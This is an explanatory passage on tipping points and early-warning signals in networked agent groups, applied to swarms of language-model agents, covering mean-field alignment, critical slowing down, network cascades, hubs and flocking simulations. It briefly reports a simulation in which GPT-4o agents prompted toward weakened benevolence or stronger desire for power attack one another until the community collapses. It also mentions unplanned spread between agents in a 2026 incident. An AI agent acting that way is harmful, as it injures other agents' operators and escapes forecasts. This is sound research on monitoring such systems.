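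The mean-field equation is accurate for a large group in which everyone influences everyone else, but less accurate when agents have only a few neighbours. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes Lars Onsager's exact result that a group on a square grid, where each agent has four neighbours, starts to align when β times the pull of one neighbour reaches about 0.4407. The total for all four neighbours is 1.76, well above the mean-field value of 1. The grid needs more pull because agents form local clusters that agree internally but not with one another. In a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, a large group never reaches lasting agreement at any temperature above zero, although the mean-field equation predicts that it should.

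Language models have a setting, also called temperature, that controls how random their output is. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* places language-model agents on a square grid and uses this setting as the only control. Varying the setting was unusual, since earlier studies of agents agreeing on a name had all kept it at a single value, according to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026). The two temperatures may not have the same effect, despite the shared name. Researchers who fitted an Ising-type model to language-model agents had to estimate its parameters from recordings.

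### Gradual and abrupt transitions

If there is no private leaning and βJ rises slowly through 1, agreement grows from zero without a jump. Physicists call this a *continuous* transition. The growth can still be fast, since m is already 0.17 at βJ = 1.01 and 0.50 at βJ = 1.1. The Vicsek model of flocking has a similar change from disorder to order, with directions in place of opinions.

A private leaning can produce an *abrupt* transition. Suppose T = 1 and J = 1.5, and the group starts with 93 of 100 agents on B. As the leaning h towards A slowly increases from zero, the majority for B shrinks only to 79 agents. When h passes about 0.21, the solution with a B majority disappears, and the group moves to 96 agents on A. An agent tested alone at this value of h would choose A only 60% of the time, so its mild preference doesn't indicate how large the group's change will be.

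The group stays on A until h falls below −0.21, so reducing h to just below 0.21 does not bring the B majority back. Because of this dependence on history, called *hysteresis*, undoing the change that caused a collapse may not restore the earlier state. Each jump occurs at a *fold bifurcation*, also called a saddle-node bifurcation, where a stable state meets an unstable one and both vanish.

Strictly speaking, only infinitely large groups have sharp transitions. In a group of 100 agents that ignore one another, chance alone typically makes m differ from zero by about 0.08, so the group looks slightly ordered when it is not. The transition was blurred in this way when Kato and Masuda (2026) simulated oscillators that gradually fall into step, in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*. They placed the transition where synchrony had covered 20% of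 the distance from its starting level to perfect synchrony.

Small groups can also flip from one majority to the other by chance. If every agent influences every other and βJ = 1.2, the average wait for a flip among N agents grows roughly as e^(0.024N). This factor is about 11 for 100 agents and about 30 billion for 1,000. A developer who tests 100 agents might see the group switch repeatedly between A and B, while 1,000 identical agents would stay with the first majority they reached.

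### Slower recovery as a warning

The mean-field model also shows why a group may give a warning before it tips. Suppose each agent reconsiders once per unit of time on average. The average opinion then moves towards tanh(βJm):

rate of change of m = tanh(βJm) − m

Near an even split, tanh(βJm) is approximately βJm, so a small deviation shrinks at the rate κ = 1 − βJ. If agents ignore one another, κ is 1 and a disturbance shrinks by 90% in 2.3 units of time. At βJ = 0.9, κ is 0.1 and the same recovery takes 23 units. This slowing of recovery as the group nears a tipping point is called *critical slowing down*. At the tipping point itself, κ reaches zero and the group no longer recovers.

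Nobody needs to disturb the group deliberately to detect it, because random shocks do so all the time. If the shocks have strength σ, the deviation from the steady state has

variance = σ² / 2κ

lag-one autocorrelation = e^(−κ)

The lag-one autocorrelation is the correlation between the deviation at one moment and the deviation one unit of time later. The variance and the autocorrelation both rise as κ falls, because the effects of each shock last longer and add to those of later shocks. When κ drops from 1 to 0.1, the variance grows tenfold and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. A monitor could in principle detect these increases from the order parameter alone, which is why researchers have tried such *early-warning signals* on lakes, climate records and many other systems.

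Before an abrupt transition, however, most of the change comes late. Near a fold, κ shrinks with the square root of the remaining distance, so it stays fairly large until the end. In the example with J = 1.5, κ is 0.61 when h is zero and still 0.45 when h is halfway to the jump. If the shocks have stayed the same, the variance has risen by only about a third at that point. It reaches six times its original value only when h has covered 98% of the distance.

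### How well the signals work in simulations

Researchers usually look for a warning by checking whether the variance keeps rising, which they measure with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 if every value is higher than the one before. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) shows that this can mislead. A simulated process with slowly growing noise but no tipping point had an average τ of 0.87, while the simulated systems that did tip scored between 0.68 and 0.84.

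Masuda's alternative, TIPMOC, uses the shape of the rise in variance. In theory, the variance grows towards infinity as the system approaches the tipping point, in proportion to 1/√(distance to that point) for a fold and 1/distance for several other types. After each new measurement, TIPMOC fits both a straight line and a curve of this kind. It raises an alarm when the curve fits much better three times in a row, and it estimates the tipping point as the point where the curve becomes infinite.

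In seven sets of 100 simulations that approached a tipping point, TIPMOC gave an alarm in 93% to 100% of runs. It gave no alarms in 100 runs of each of two models without a tipping point, though the true false-alarm rate in each model could still be up to about 3%. It was much worse at locating the tipping point. Depending on the system, only 21% to 91% of its estimates were within a tenth of the initial distance to the tipping point from the true value. The earliest alarms tended to place the tipping point too close. TIPMOC also had up to 50 settings of the changing condition and 100 measurements at each, far more than most real monitoring provides. Masuda did not apply it to real data because experimental evidence that variance grows in this way near tipping points is still limited.

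### Warnings from part of a network

Collecting a long series of measurements takes time, so some researchers instead measure how much the agents differ from one another at a single moment. On a network, this can be badly misleading. Masuda (2026) proves in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points* that the expected variance across agents is the sum of one part from lasting differences between them, such as some having more contacts, and another from random fluctuations. Only the part from random fluctuations can grow without limit near a tipping point. If the lasting differences shrink at the same time, the total variance may fall as the tipping point approaches.

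The second part grows only if the fluctuation that is about to run out of control affects some agents more than others. In the simple Ising group where every agent influences every other, this fluctuation moves all agents together, so the differences between them give no strong warning and a monitor has to follow the group's average over time. According to the theory, other common measures, such as the skewness of the agents' states, may rise near a tipping point on one network and fall on another.

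Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026), in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, remove most of the lasting differences between agents by subtracting each agent's own earlier state, measured far from the tipping point. They simulated 40 networks under ten conditions, with models of species, epidemics, genes and coupled two-state units, and tested whether the variance rose more and more steeply before the group tipped. The corrected variance did so in at least 85% of networks under eight of the conditions, and in 60% under the worst. The uncorrected variance did so in at most 20% when weakening connections caused the collapse. Watching a random fifth of the agents worked almost as well as watching all of them. Every simulation contained a tipping event, so these detection rates don't show how often the method would raise a false alarm. The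 method also assumes that the earlier state was safe, which the operator of a new swarm may not know.

The choice of signal matters more when an observer can see only a few agents. Kato and Masuda watched three to five oscillators in networks of 43 to 217 and used TIPMOC to detect the approach of synchrony. They compared three signals: how closely the watched oscillators were in step, the variance of that synchrony over time, and the average variance of each oscillator around its own steady rotation. The table gives the percentage of 900 simulations in which each signal triggered an alarm before the transition.

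| Oscillators watched | Synchrony | Variance of synchrony | Variance around own rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Best few, chosen near the transition | 90 | 1 | 100 |
| Best few, chosen halfway to it | 56 | 2 | 88 |
| Few with most contacts | 76 | 5 | 91 |
| Few with fewest contacts | 9 | 0 | 35 |
| Random few | 38 | 2 | 82 |

The variance of the order parameter, the textbook warning sign, works perfectly when all agents are observed but almost never when only some are. A monitor that covers a few agents should therefore also track how much each one fluctuates. Most observers cannot choose the best agents to monitor, because doing so requires watching the whole network at least once. Kato and Masuda could not measure false alarms, because all their simulations moved towards synchrony.

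Even an observer who sees every agent may be measuring the wrong thing. A system with many variables usually tips in one direction, and most measurements mix that direction with others that remain stable. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026) calculate the variance of such a mixture in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*. Suppose the part that is about to tip contributes 1 unit of variance and the stable part contributes 10. When the first grows tenfold, the total rises only from 11 to 20. The warning appears only very close to the tipping point, and anyone who ignores the stable part will think the tipping point is further away than it is. In a swarm, the stable part might be ordinary variation in message traffic. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen conclude that the absence of a signal does not rule out an approaching transition.

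### Why warnings fail

Critical slowing down occurs only if the group loses its stability gradually. A small group can flip by chance without losing stability first. At βJ = 1.2, the recovery rate of an established majority is constant at about 0.32, so neither its variance nor its autocorrelation will show a trend before a random run of choices overturns it. A condition can also change too quickly for the group to keep up, or jump straight past the tipping point. For example, if an operator replaces the model behind every agent overnight, there is no series of slowly worsening states to measure.

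Even when the change is gradual, a forecaster has to assume that it will continue. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*. Near a fold, κ² falls in a straight line if the outside condition changes steadily, so they estimated κ from the autocorrelation and extended the line into the future. They measured the skill of these forecasts by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen case that tips gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case that does not. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

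The forecasts were good shortly before the tipping point and over short horizons, but they quickly became less accurate at longer range, even in this ideal case. When the outside condition came close to the tipping point and then turned back, the method correctly detected that the system was losing stability but wrongly predicted a collapse. An operator who reduces the load on a swarm in time would cause this kind of false alarm.

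Ashwin and colleagues found that forecasts did worst in *accelerating cascades*, in which a slow system tips and drives a faster one. Their climate example is the Greenland ice sheet, whose meltwater could disturb the Atlantic Ocean's circulation and flows most heavily while the ice sheet is collapsing. If the faster system responds only to this temporary push, it can tip before the slower one has finished, and its earlier behaviour gives no sign of whether the push will be strong enough. In that case, forecasts for the faster system were no better than guessing except during the slower one's collapse, but they kept some skill when the slow system exerted a steady influence instead. Software agents that react within seconds to a slowly changing market or network could form a similar cascade, and the slower system would then be the one to monitor.

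Studies that start from known collapses can make warning signals look more reliable than they are. *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026) detected critical slowing down in 88.2% of students before they left a course. That figure means little without knowing what share of the students who stayed showed the same signal. Ashwin and colleagues also warn against choosing the variable, the filter and the alarm threshold to fit past events, which is another form of overfitting.

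The rarer an event is, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 swarms are close to tipping, and a signal detects 90% of them but also goes off in 10% of the safe ones. It will produce 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only about 8% of the swarms that trigger an alarm are close to tipping.

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compared honeybee colonies that collapsed with colonies that survived, using temperature records from ten hives in northern Italy. Five colonies had a mite infestation and collapsed, while five received treatment and stayed almost free of mites. The AUC for variance was 0.32 in daily data and 0.53 in measurements taken every 20 minutes. For autocorrelation it was 0.48 and 0.38. The signals were about as common in healthy hives as in doomed ones,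 or more common. A falling average temperature, which can be measured without any theory of tipping points, did slightly better, at 0.57 and 0.66. These figures are rough because there were so few hives, but they give no reason to prefer variance or autocorrelation.

Proverbio and colleagues analysed three models of a bee colony and found that, as the theory predicts, all of them recover more slowly from disturbances before collapse. But in simulations of one of these models, the signals became statistically reliable only after about 1,600 days of data, and mites can destroy a colony within one or two years. A single year of simulated data produced no lasting signal, however often they sampled it. In the real hives, temperature was also a poor guide to the colony's strength, and its natural fluctuations were already strongly autocorrelated.

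### Tests on populations of AI agents

No one appears to have published a measurement of how often these signals give correct and false alarms before a population of language-model agents tips. The closest work is *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a community of 25 agents running on GPT-4o. Each day the agents chose factories to work in, exchanged messages, and could give resources to one another or attack. Agents that ran out of resources disappeared. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or weaken particular values and varied the share of agents that received them.

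The community's average size over time shifted suddenly when about 25% of agents had weakened benevolence, and also when about 75% had a strengthened desire for power. To measure how close the community was to collapse, Zhang and colleagues estimated how its population tended to change from each size. They found a stable size to which the community tended to return and a lower threshold below which it tended to keep shrinking. The gap between the two was 19.0 agents in the unmodified community, 11.2 when all agents had a weakened desire for power and 5.4 when all had weakened benevolence.

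This gap is a useful measure of vulnerability, and unlike variance it shows how large a shock the group can survive. But calculating it requires runs that reach the dangerous sizes, so it is more useful for diagnosing a simulated community than for warning of collapse in a live one. Zhang and colleagues also analysed critical slowing down to compare communities with different values. They describe these methods as empirical diagnostics and caution that the thresholds for collapse depend on the language model.

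Warning signs would be easier to test properly with software agents than with bees. A developer can run many copies of a group, some heading for a tipping point and some not, and count the alarms in each set. The developer can also measure the recovery rate directly, rather than infer it from random fluctuations, by changing the opinions of ten agents in a hundred and timing how long the group takes to return to its earlier state. Restarting the group many times from the same state would show how often chance causes a transition.

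## How network structure shapes spread and agreement

The mean-field equation fails for agents in a ring because it ignores who is connected to whom. Those connections affect how fast a message spreads, how quickly a group agrees, and which agents an operator most needs to protect. Some of these effects follow from the links alone, but others also depend on how agents respond to their contacts. The same link may therefore speed up one behaviour and block another.

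### The small-world model

Many real networks are small worlds, with both tight clusters and short chains between agents. The simplest models have only one of these properties. If agents stand in a ring and know only their neighbours, their contacts overlap but the chains between distant agents are long. If links are random, chains are short but contacts hardly overlap. In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz found a procedure that produces both properties at once, which Barrat and Weigt, in *On the properties of small-world network models*, analyse in detail:

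1. Place N agents in a circle and link each one to its K nearest neighbours, half of them on each side.
2. Go round the circle and consider each link once. With probability p, leave one end in place and move the other end to a random agent, avoiding duplicate links.

Two numbers describe the resulting network. *Clustering*, C, is the share of pairs of an agent's contacts that also have a link to each other, averaged over all agents. *Average path length*, L, is the number of links in the shortest chain between two agents, averaged over all pairs. Before any rewiring,

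C = 3(K − 2) / (4(K − 1))

L = N(N + K − 2) / (2K(N − 1))

In a ring lattice of 1,000 agents (N) with 10 contacts each (K), the clustering coefficient C is 0.67 and the average path length L is about 50. In a random network of the same size, C is roughly K/N, or 0.01, and L is roughly ln N / ln K, or 3.

A triangle of three linked agents survives rewiring only if none of its links moves, so clustering falls slowly:

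C(p) ≈ C(0) × (1 − p)³

Rewiring 1% of the links (50 out of 5,000) lowers C only from 0.67 to 0.65 but cuts L to around 10, because each long-range link is a shortcut for the agents near its ends as well as for the two it joins. Barrat and Weigt found that for large rings, the number of rewired links needed to halve L does not grow with the size of the ring.

*Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) puts the small-world range at roughly 1% to 10% rewiring. In an example from Runestone Academy's *WS Models* with 4,039 agents and 44 contacts each, rewiring 5% of links reduces the average path length (L) from 46 to 3.2 and leaves the clustering coefficient (C) at 0.63. A real dataset has similar values, with an L of 3.7 and a C of 0.61. The 5% came from trial and error, so the match does not test the model.

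Shortcuts are easy to miss. In the example with 50 rewired links, about 90% of agents have no shortcut, so an operator who inspected a few agents' contacts would probably see an ordinary ring.

### What shortcuts speed up

Shortcuts make something spread faster if one contact is enough to pass it on, as with a file or a piece of news. Suppose every agent that receives a message forwards it to all its contacts at the next step. The message takes 100 steps to reach the agent on the opposite side of the ring of 1,000, but only about five or six to reach everyone on a random network.

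Shortcuts also help agents that average their opinions. Suppose each agent moves continuously towards its contacts:

rate of change of xᵢ = sum over contacts j of (xⱼ − xᵢ)

The *Laplacian* is a matrix with each agent's degree on the diagonal and −1 for every link. Its eigenvalues are the rates at which different patterns of disagreement fade. The smallest is always zero and corresponds to complete agreement. The second smallest, λ₂, is called the *algebraic connectivity* and is the rate at which the most persistent disagreement fades. On the ring of 1,000 agents, that disagreement is between opposite sides of the circle, and λ₂ is about 0.0022, so removing 90% of the disagreement takes about 1,060 units of time. On a random network with 10 contacts per agent, λ₂ is about 4 and the same reduction takes 0.6 units. Reza Olfati-Saber reported in 2005 that random rewiring could raise algebraic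 connectivity a thousandfold or more without adding links.

Agents that each have their own rhythm, such as oscillators, are harder to analyse. In 1998 Louis Pecora and Thomas Carroll introduced the *master stability* approach for identical oscillators, which tests whether small deviations die out when all the oscillators start in step. Every deviation is a mixture of patterns, one for each eigenvalue λ of the Laplacian, and each pattern behaves like a single oscillator with coupling strength σλ, where σ is the strength of one link. The group stays in step if the largest Lyapunov exponent is negative for every pattern except the one in which all oscillators move together.

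For many oscillators, the exponent is negative only if σλ falls within a certain window. Suppose this window is 0.2 to 5. On the ring, the non-zero eigenvalues range from 0.0022 to about 13.5. Any σ large enough to bring σλ into the window for the smallest eigenvalue pushes it far above the window for the largest, so the ring cannot stay in step at any coupling strength. On the random network, the eigenvalues range from about 4 to 16, and any σ between 0.05 and 0.31 works.

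Agreement on a shared convention follows a similar pattern. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) reviews a model in which random pairs of neighbours talk about an object. The speaker uses one of the names it knows. If the hearer knows that name too, both forget all others. If not, the hearer adds it to its list. The number of conversations needed for all N agents to agree grows as N³ on a ring but only as N^1.5 on a small-world network. Ten times as many agents therefore need 1,000 times as many conversations on the ring and about 30 times as many on the small-world network. Early in a run, however, the small-world network behaves like a ring and forms local groups that each share a name. Its shortcuts speed up agreement only after a time proportional to N/p², where p is the probability that a link is rewired into a shortcut. A short test could therefore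 lead to a large overestimate of how long the agents will take to agree.

Shortcuts can make agreement possible where it was not before. The Ising model never reaches lasting agreement on a large ring. Barrat and Weigt found that when any fixed share of the links is rewired, however small, a large enough network does agree below some temperature.

### When one contact is not enough

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, argue that these results do not apply to every behaviour. A *simple contagion* can spread to someone through contact with one adopter, while a *complex contagion* requires contact with at least two different adopters, and repeated contact with the same one does not count. For example, people may want to hear a strange story from several sources before they believe it, or see several friends join a protest before they take the risk.

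A shortcut is usually a single link between distant parts of the network, so it cannot deliver two independent confirmations. Centola and Macy therefore measure the *width* of a bridge, the number of links between one neighbourhood and the next. On a ring where each agent has K contacts and adopts after a of them have adopted,

widest available bridge = K(K + 2) / 8

width needed = a(a + 1) / 2

On a ring where each node has 10 contacts, the widest bridge has 15 links. A simple contagion needs only one of these links to spread, and one that requires two adopting contacts per node needs three, so some links can be rewired without stopping either. A contagion that requires five adopting contacts needs all 15 links, so moving a single link can stop it. A contagion that requires six cannot spread on the ring.

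Rewiring links at random creates new bridges and breaks old ones. Centola and Macy simulated 40,000 agents on a grid, each with eight contacts. When agents adopted a behaviour only after two of their contacts had, a little rewiring did not help, a moderate amount made the behaviour spread faster, and too much stopped it. Once the share of random links passed a tipping point, the behaviour abruptly went from spreading in nearly all of 100 runs to spreading in almost none.

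Most of these calculations assume that an agent never adopts after contact with just one adopter. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018) shows how much this assumption matters. It models a ring of n agents with four contacts each. An agent always adopts if two of its contacts have adopted, and adopts with a small probability q per step if only one has. Without rewiring, the behaviour takes n/2 steps to reach everyone. If random links replace the half of the links that join second-nearest neighbours, the time grows roughly as √n/q. A hundredfold increase in n then makes spread take 100 times as long on the ring but only about ten times as long with random links. For a large enough group, rewiring therefore speeds up spread even when q is tiny. In simulations with 1,000 agents, it did so once q exceeded about 0.7%.

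Eckles and colleagues also simulated spread on hundreds of real social networks, from villages in China, India and Uganda to Facebook friendships at American colleges. With q at 5%, rewiring a random 10% of links shortened the average time a behaviour took to reach 90% of people in all five collections of networks. In the Chinese villages, adding 10% more random links sped up adoption more than adding 25% more links between people who already had a contact in common.

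Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off between reach and reinforcement*, explain why both sides can be right. In their model, each exposure to an adopter persuades an agent with probability p₁ until it has met enough different adopters, and with a higher probability p₂ after that. Random links reach more new agents, while clustered links supply more confirmation. A behaviour can spread widely on a random network if each adopter persuades at least one other agent on average. If adopters have K contacts and stay influential for T steps, this requires

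p₁ > 1 − (1 − 1/(K − 1))^(1/T)

With 10 contacts, the minimum is about 11% if adopters are influential for one step and 2.3% if for five. Wan and colleagues compared clustered and random networks over the whole range of p₁ and p₂. Even under the most favourable conditions, clustered networks reached at least 5% more of the population in only 22% of cases. This advantage required p₂ to be nearly twice p₁, and studies of people rarely find a ratio above two. If adopters stay influential indefinitely, clustering helps only when p₁ is almost zero.

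A forecaster worried about rapid spread among people is therefore safer assuming random links. Software agents could be different, because a programmer can enforce a two-confirmation rule in code and make p₁ exactly zero. If the rule is only an instruction in a prompt, a language model might sometimes act on a single source, and over a long run even rare lapses could let a behaviour spread across a shortcut. A message in a shared log can also influence agents long after it was posted.

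### When one agent can start a cascade

Other agents respond to the share of their contacts that have adopted, not the number. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, used this rule to explain why small shocks occasionally set off very large cascades. Each agent adopts once at least a share φ of its contacts have adopted. One adopter among k contacts is a share of 1/k, so a single adopter can make an agent adopt only if k is at most 1/φ. Agents that meet this condition are called *vulnerable*. If φ is 0.18, an agent with five contacts is vulnerable because one contact is 20% of them, but an agent with six is not because one contact is 16.7%.

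In a large, sparse random network, two early adopters rarely share a contact, so at first a cascade can spread only through vulnerable agents. To find out whether it grows, suppose an adopter exposes one of its contacts. Agents with more links are more likely to be at the end of any given link, so this contact has degree k with probability kP(k)/z, where P(k) is the share of agents with degree k and z is the average degree. If the contact is vulnerable, it adopts and exposes its k − 1 other contacts. The average number of new exposures is therefore

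R = (1/z) × sum over k of k(k − 1) ρ(k) P(k)

where ρ(k) is the probability that an agent with k contacts is vulnerable. A single adopter can start a large cascade only if R is greater than 1.

The table gives R for random networks when φ is 0.18 for every agent.

| Average degree | New exposures per exposure (R) | Large cascade possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | No |
| 3 | 1.94 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.33 | Yes |
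| 6 | 0.91 | No |
| 10 | 0.10 | No |

Large cascades are possible when the average degree is between about 1.02 and 5.8. Below this range, the network consists of small separate pieces. Above it, most agents have too many contacts for a single contact to persuade them. Adding links can therefore make a group more stable, whereas extra links only help a simple contagion spread.

Near the upper limit, most starting adopters persuade hardly anyone, but a rare one can trigger a cascade through almost the entire network. This makes large cascades easy to miss in testing. If one starting agent in 500 can trigger one, 100 tests with randomly chosen starting agents have about an 82% chance of producing none.

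The formula applies only when very few agents adopt at the start. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* points out that large cascades occur at any threshold if there are enough initial adopters. Clustering can also make the formula wrong, because two early adopters may then share a contact and together tip it when neither could alone.

### Hubs

The small-world model gives all agents a similar number of contacts, but many real networks have hubs. Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed that hubs form because a network grows and each newcomer is more likely to link to agents that already have many contacts. In their model, the share of agents with k contacts falls as k^−3, so agents with 200 contacts are one-eighth as common as agents with 100.

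Suppose that every agent in one very large random network has four contacts. In another, 1% of agents are hubs with 200 contacts each and the rest have two, so the average is still almost exactly four. About half of all links in the hub network lead to a hub, so an agent at the end of a random link has 100 further contacts on average, compared with three in the equal network. If an agent can pick up a message from a single contact, the message can therefore spread widely in the hub network when each link transmits it with a probability above 1%, compared with 33% in the equal network.

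For agents with a threshold of 0.18, hubs have the opposite effect. Every agent in the equal network is vulnerable and R is 3, so one adopter can start a large cascade. In the hub network, a hub adopts only after 36 of its contacts have. Only the agents with two contacts are vulnerable and R is about 0.5, so a cascade from one adopter soon dies out. *Mitigation of cascading failures in complex networks* makes the same general point, that when the threshold is a share of contacts, an agent with many contacts needs more of them to adopt first.

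If agents instead adopt once a fixed number of their contacts have, hubs become easy to persuade. A hub that needs two adopters among its contacts will typically have them once 1% of the population has adopted, while an agent with only two contacts needs both to adopt. A forecaster therefore has to know whether agents respond to the number or the share of their contacts who have adopted, as well as where the hubs are.

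Hubs can also prevent synchronisation. In any network, the ratio of the largest Laplacian eigenvalue to λ₂ is at least the highest degree divided by the lowest. In the hub network this ratio is at least 100, but the window from 0.2 to 5 allows a ratio of at most 25, so those oscillators could not stay in step at any coupling strength. The naming game is less sensitive to hubs. Baronchelli reports that the time to agreement grows at about the same rate, roughly N^1.4, with or without hubs, although hubs may have to remember many more competing names before agreement.

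A network with hubs stays connected even after many agents fail at random. If a share f of agents fails, each link still leads to a working agent with probability 1 − f. A large connected group remains as long as (1 − f) times the average number of further contacts is greater than 1. The equal network therefore loses this group after about 67% of its agents fail, while the hub network keeps it until about 99% have failed.

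Targeting only the hubs removes just 1% of agents, but the remaining agents lose half their links. An agent at the end of a surviving link then has only 0.5 further contacts on average, so the network breaks into small fragments. An operator could shut down the hubs to stop a harmful message, and an attacker could do the same to disable a useful swarm. The calculation assumes that the work of failed agents disappears with them. If it passes to their neighbours, a single failure may overload those neighbours and start a cascade.

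### What the map of links leaves out

Green (2023), in *Emergence in complex networks of simple agents*, argues that a network's properties arise from interactions between its members rather than from the members' own properties. But those interactions include how agents respond to each other, and a small change in their responses can alter the outcome on the same network. In the standard naming game, both agents forget all other names after a successful conversation. If they forget only with a low enough probability, two or more names survive indefinitely. If only the speaker forgets, everyone still agrees eventually, but it takes much longer.

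The averaging example has the same weakness. In any connected network with two-way links, the group settles on the average of its starting opinions. If one agent in a group of 1,000 never changes its opinion, everyone eventually adopts that agent's opinion instead. Algebraic connectivity predicts how fast the original group will agree, but it doesn't show whether such an agent is present. For language-model agents, researchers have to measure directly how agents respond to each other.

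Links can also change while a behaviour is spreading. *Threshold Cascade Dynamics in Coevolving Networks* studies this case, using the fixed network, where cascades need an average degree between two limits, as a benchmark. Suppose φ is 0.18 and the average degree is 3, so that R is 1.94 on a fixed network. If agents replace half of their links to new adopters with links to non-adopters before those new adopters can influence them, R falls to about 0.97 and the cascade dies out.

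New links can have the opposite effect. Before the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the planned network had no links, so any forecast based on it would have ruled out spread between agents.

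## Simulation from simple rules to societies of language models

Formulas for a fixed network stop working once agents make and break contacts, so forecasters usually turn to an agent-based model, a simulation that gives each agent its own rules and computes the group's behaviour step by step. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, trace the method in social science to the early 1970s, when Thomas Schelling used it to study segregation. In his model, residents moved only if too few of their neighbours belonged to their own group. Even residents who would have accepted a mixed street often ended up in separate districts.

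### Building and testing an agent-based model

A modeller first decides what each agent can sense, what it remembers and how it chooses. Even a seemingly technical decision, such as whether agents update together or one at a time, can change the result. In an earlier example, two teams of 50 copied each other's majority at the same time and swapped options forever. If one randomly chosen agent moves at a time instead, both teams have the same majority as soon as one team's majority changes, and all 100 agents end up agreeing.

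The modeller then *calibrates* the model by choosing its unknown numbers so that its output matches observations. A good match does not prove that the rule is right. Suppose a developer has recorded many runs of a group of 100 agents, each starting from an even split, and A has won half of them. Under one candidate rule, a randomly chosen agent picks A with probability x, the share of the group on A. Under another, the probability is x² / (x² + (1 − x)²), which makes the agent pick the majority option more often than its share. Both rules make A win half the time from an even start, so the developer cannot use the record of winners to choose between them. But if 60 agents start on A, A wins 60% of the time under the first rule and about 98% under the second.

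*Sensitivity analysis* measures how much the output depends on the modeller's choices. Larooij and Törnberg note that its cost grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with five values each already make about 9.8 million combinations. Changing one parameter at a time is far cheaper but can miss effects that need two changes at once. Modellers therefore often sample combinations at random and calculate, for each parameter X, the share of the variance in the outcome Y that X accounts for alone:

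S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

Suppose a cascade happens only if two settings are both high, and each is high in half the sampled runs. Raising just one setting in a run where both are low doesn't cause a cascade. The formula attributes a third of the variance to each setting alone, and the remaining third comes from their combination.

*Validation* means checking whether the model represents the real system well enough. Larooij and Törnberg sort the methods by whether they use outside evidence and whether they rely on judgement or measurement. Asking people whether the agents seem human and statistically comparing the output with real data both use outside evidence, but the first relies on judgement and the second on measurement. They adopt the simulation researcher Robert Sargent's standard of *operational validity*, which requires the output to be accurate enough for the model's purpose across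 the conditions in which people will use it. If someone will use a model of 100 agents to approve a deployment of 10,000, validating it therefore requires evidence about larger groups.

Larooij and Törnberg describe a replication crisis in agent-based modelling that began before language models were used. Other researchers could almost never reproduce the results, and some findings turned out to be caused by software bugs.

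### The Vicsek model of flocking

Even a simulation with a simple rule and no bugs can give the wrong forecast. In 1995 Tamás Vicsek and colleagues reduced flocking to a single tendency, which is to fly the way nearby birds are flying. Their model puts N birds in a square box whose opposite edges join up, so that a bird leaving on the right reappears on the left. All birds fly at the same speed, v. At each step,

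new direction = average direction of all birds within distance r + random error

new position = old position + v in the direction of flight

The average includes the bird itself, and the error is equally likely to take any value between −η/2 and +η/2, where η is the amount of noise. The model averages directions by adding them as arrows, because the ordinary average of 350° and 10° is 180°, almost opposite to both birds' directions. A bird flying at 0° with neighbours at 30°, 60° and 90° gets an average of 45°. If η is 60°, its next direction is between 15° and 75°. If η is 360°, the neighbours have no influence on its direction.

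The order parameter is the length of all the velocities added together, divided by its largest possible value:

φ = |v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N| / (N v)

It is 1 when all birds fly the same way and 0 when two equal flocks fly in opposite directions. When the directions are random, it averages about 0.89/√N for N birds, which is 0.14 for 40 birds and 0.009 for 10,000.

Moving birds carry their direction to new neighbours, which is enough to keep a whole flock aligned. If the birds turned but never moved, the model would behave like a two-dimensional magnet, and any noise would stop a very large group from lining up.

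Vicsek and colleagues simulated groups of 40 to 10,000 birds. As they lowered the noise η below a critical value η_c, φ rose smoothly from near zero, roughly in proportion to (η_c − η)^0.45, so the transition looked continuous.

In 2004 Guillaume Grégoire and Hugues Chaté ran larger simulations and found a jump. Near the transition, the birds gather into dense bands that move through a sparse, disordered background, and the system switches between having bands and having none. Bands don't have room to form properly in a small box, so the jump looks like a smooth curve.

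The average of φ hides this switching, so physicists also look at its spread, using a quantity called the Binder cumulant:

G = 1 − ⟨φ⁴⟩ / (3⟨φ²⟩²)

where ⟨ ⟩ means the average over time. A steadily ordered flock has a G of 2/3 and a disordered one a G of 1/3. A system that is ordered for a tenth of the time and close to φ = 0 for the rest has a G of about −2.3. A deep dip below zero that gets sharper in larger boxes is therefore a sign of an abrupt transition.

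The dispute lasted several years. In 2007 Máté Nagy, István Daruka and Vicsek argued that the bands were caused by the birds' high speed and the artificial edges of the box, and that the transition stayed continuous at low speeds. Chaté and colleagues answered in 2008 that the transition is also abrupt for slow birds, but that the jump appears only in even larger groups. The jump appears in smaller groups when birds misjudge their neighbours' directions than when they make mistakes in turning. Most physicists now accept that the transition is abrupt.

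Mistaking an abrupt transition for a continuous one matters to forecasters because abrupt changes give less warning and may be hard to reverse. Simulating ten thousand birds was not enough to tell the two apart, even though the researchers knew the rule exactly. Researchers can reduce the risk of this mistake by simulating groups of several sizes and checking whether the results still change as the group grows. They have separately tested whether real animals follow such a rule, using locusts and robots.

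### Whether a shortcut can replace simulation

Larger simulations take more computation, and Stephen Wolfram argued in the 1980s that many systems have no formula that would let us skip the steps. A system is *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find out what it will do much faster than by running it.

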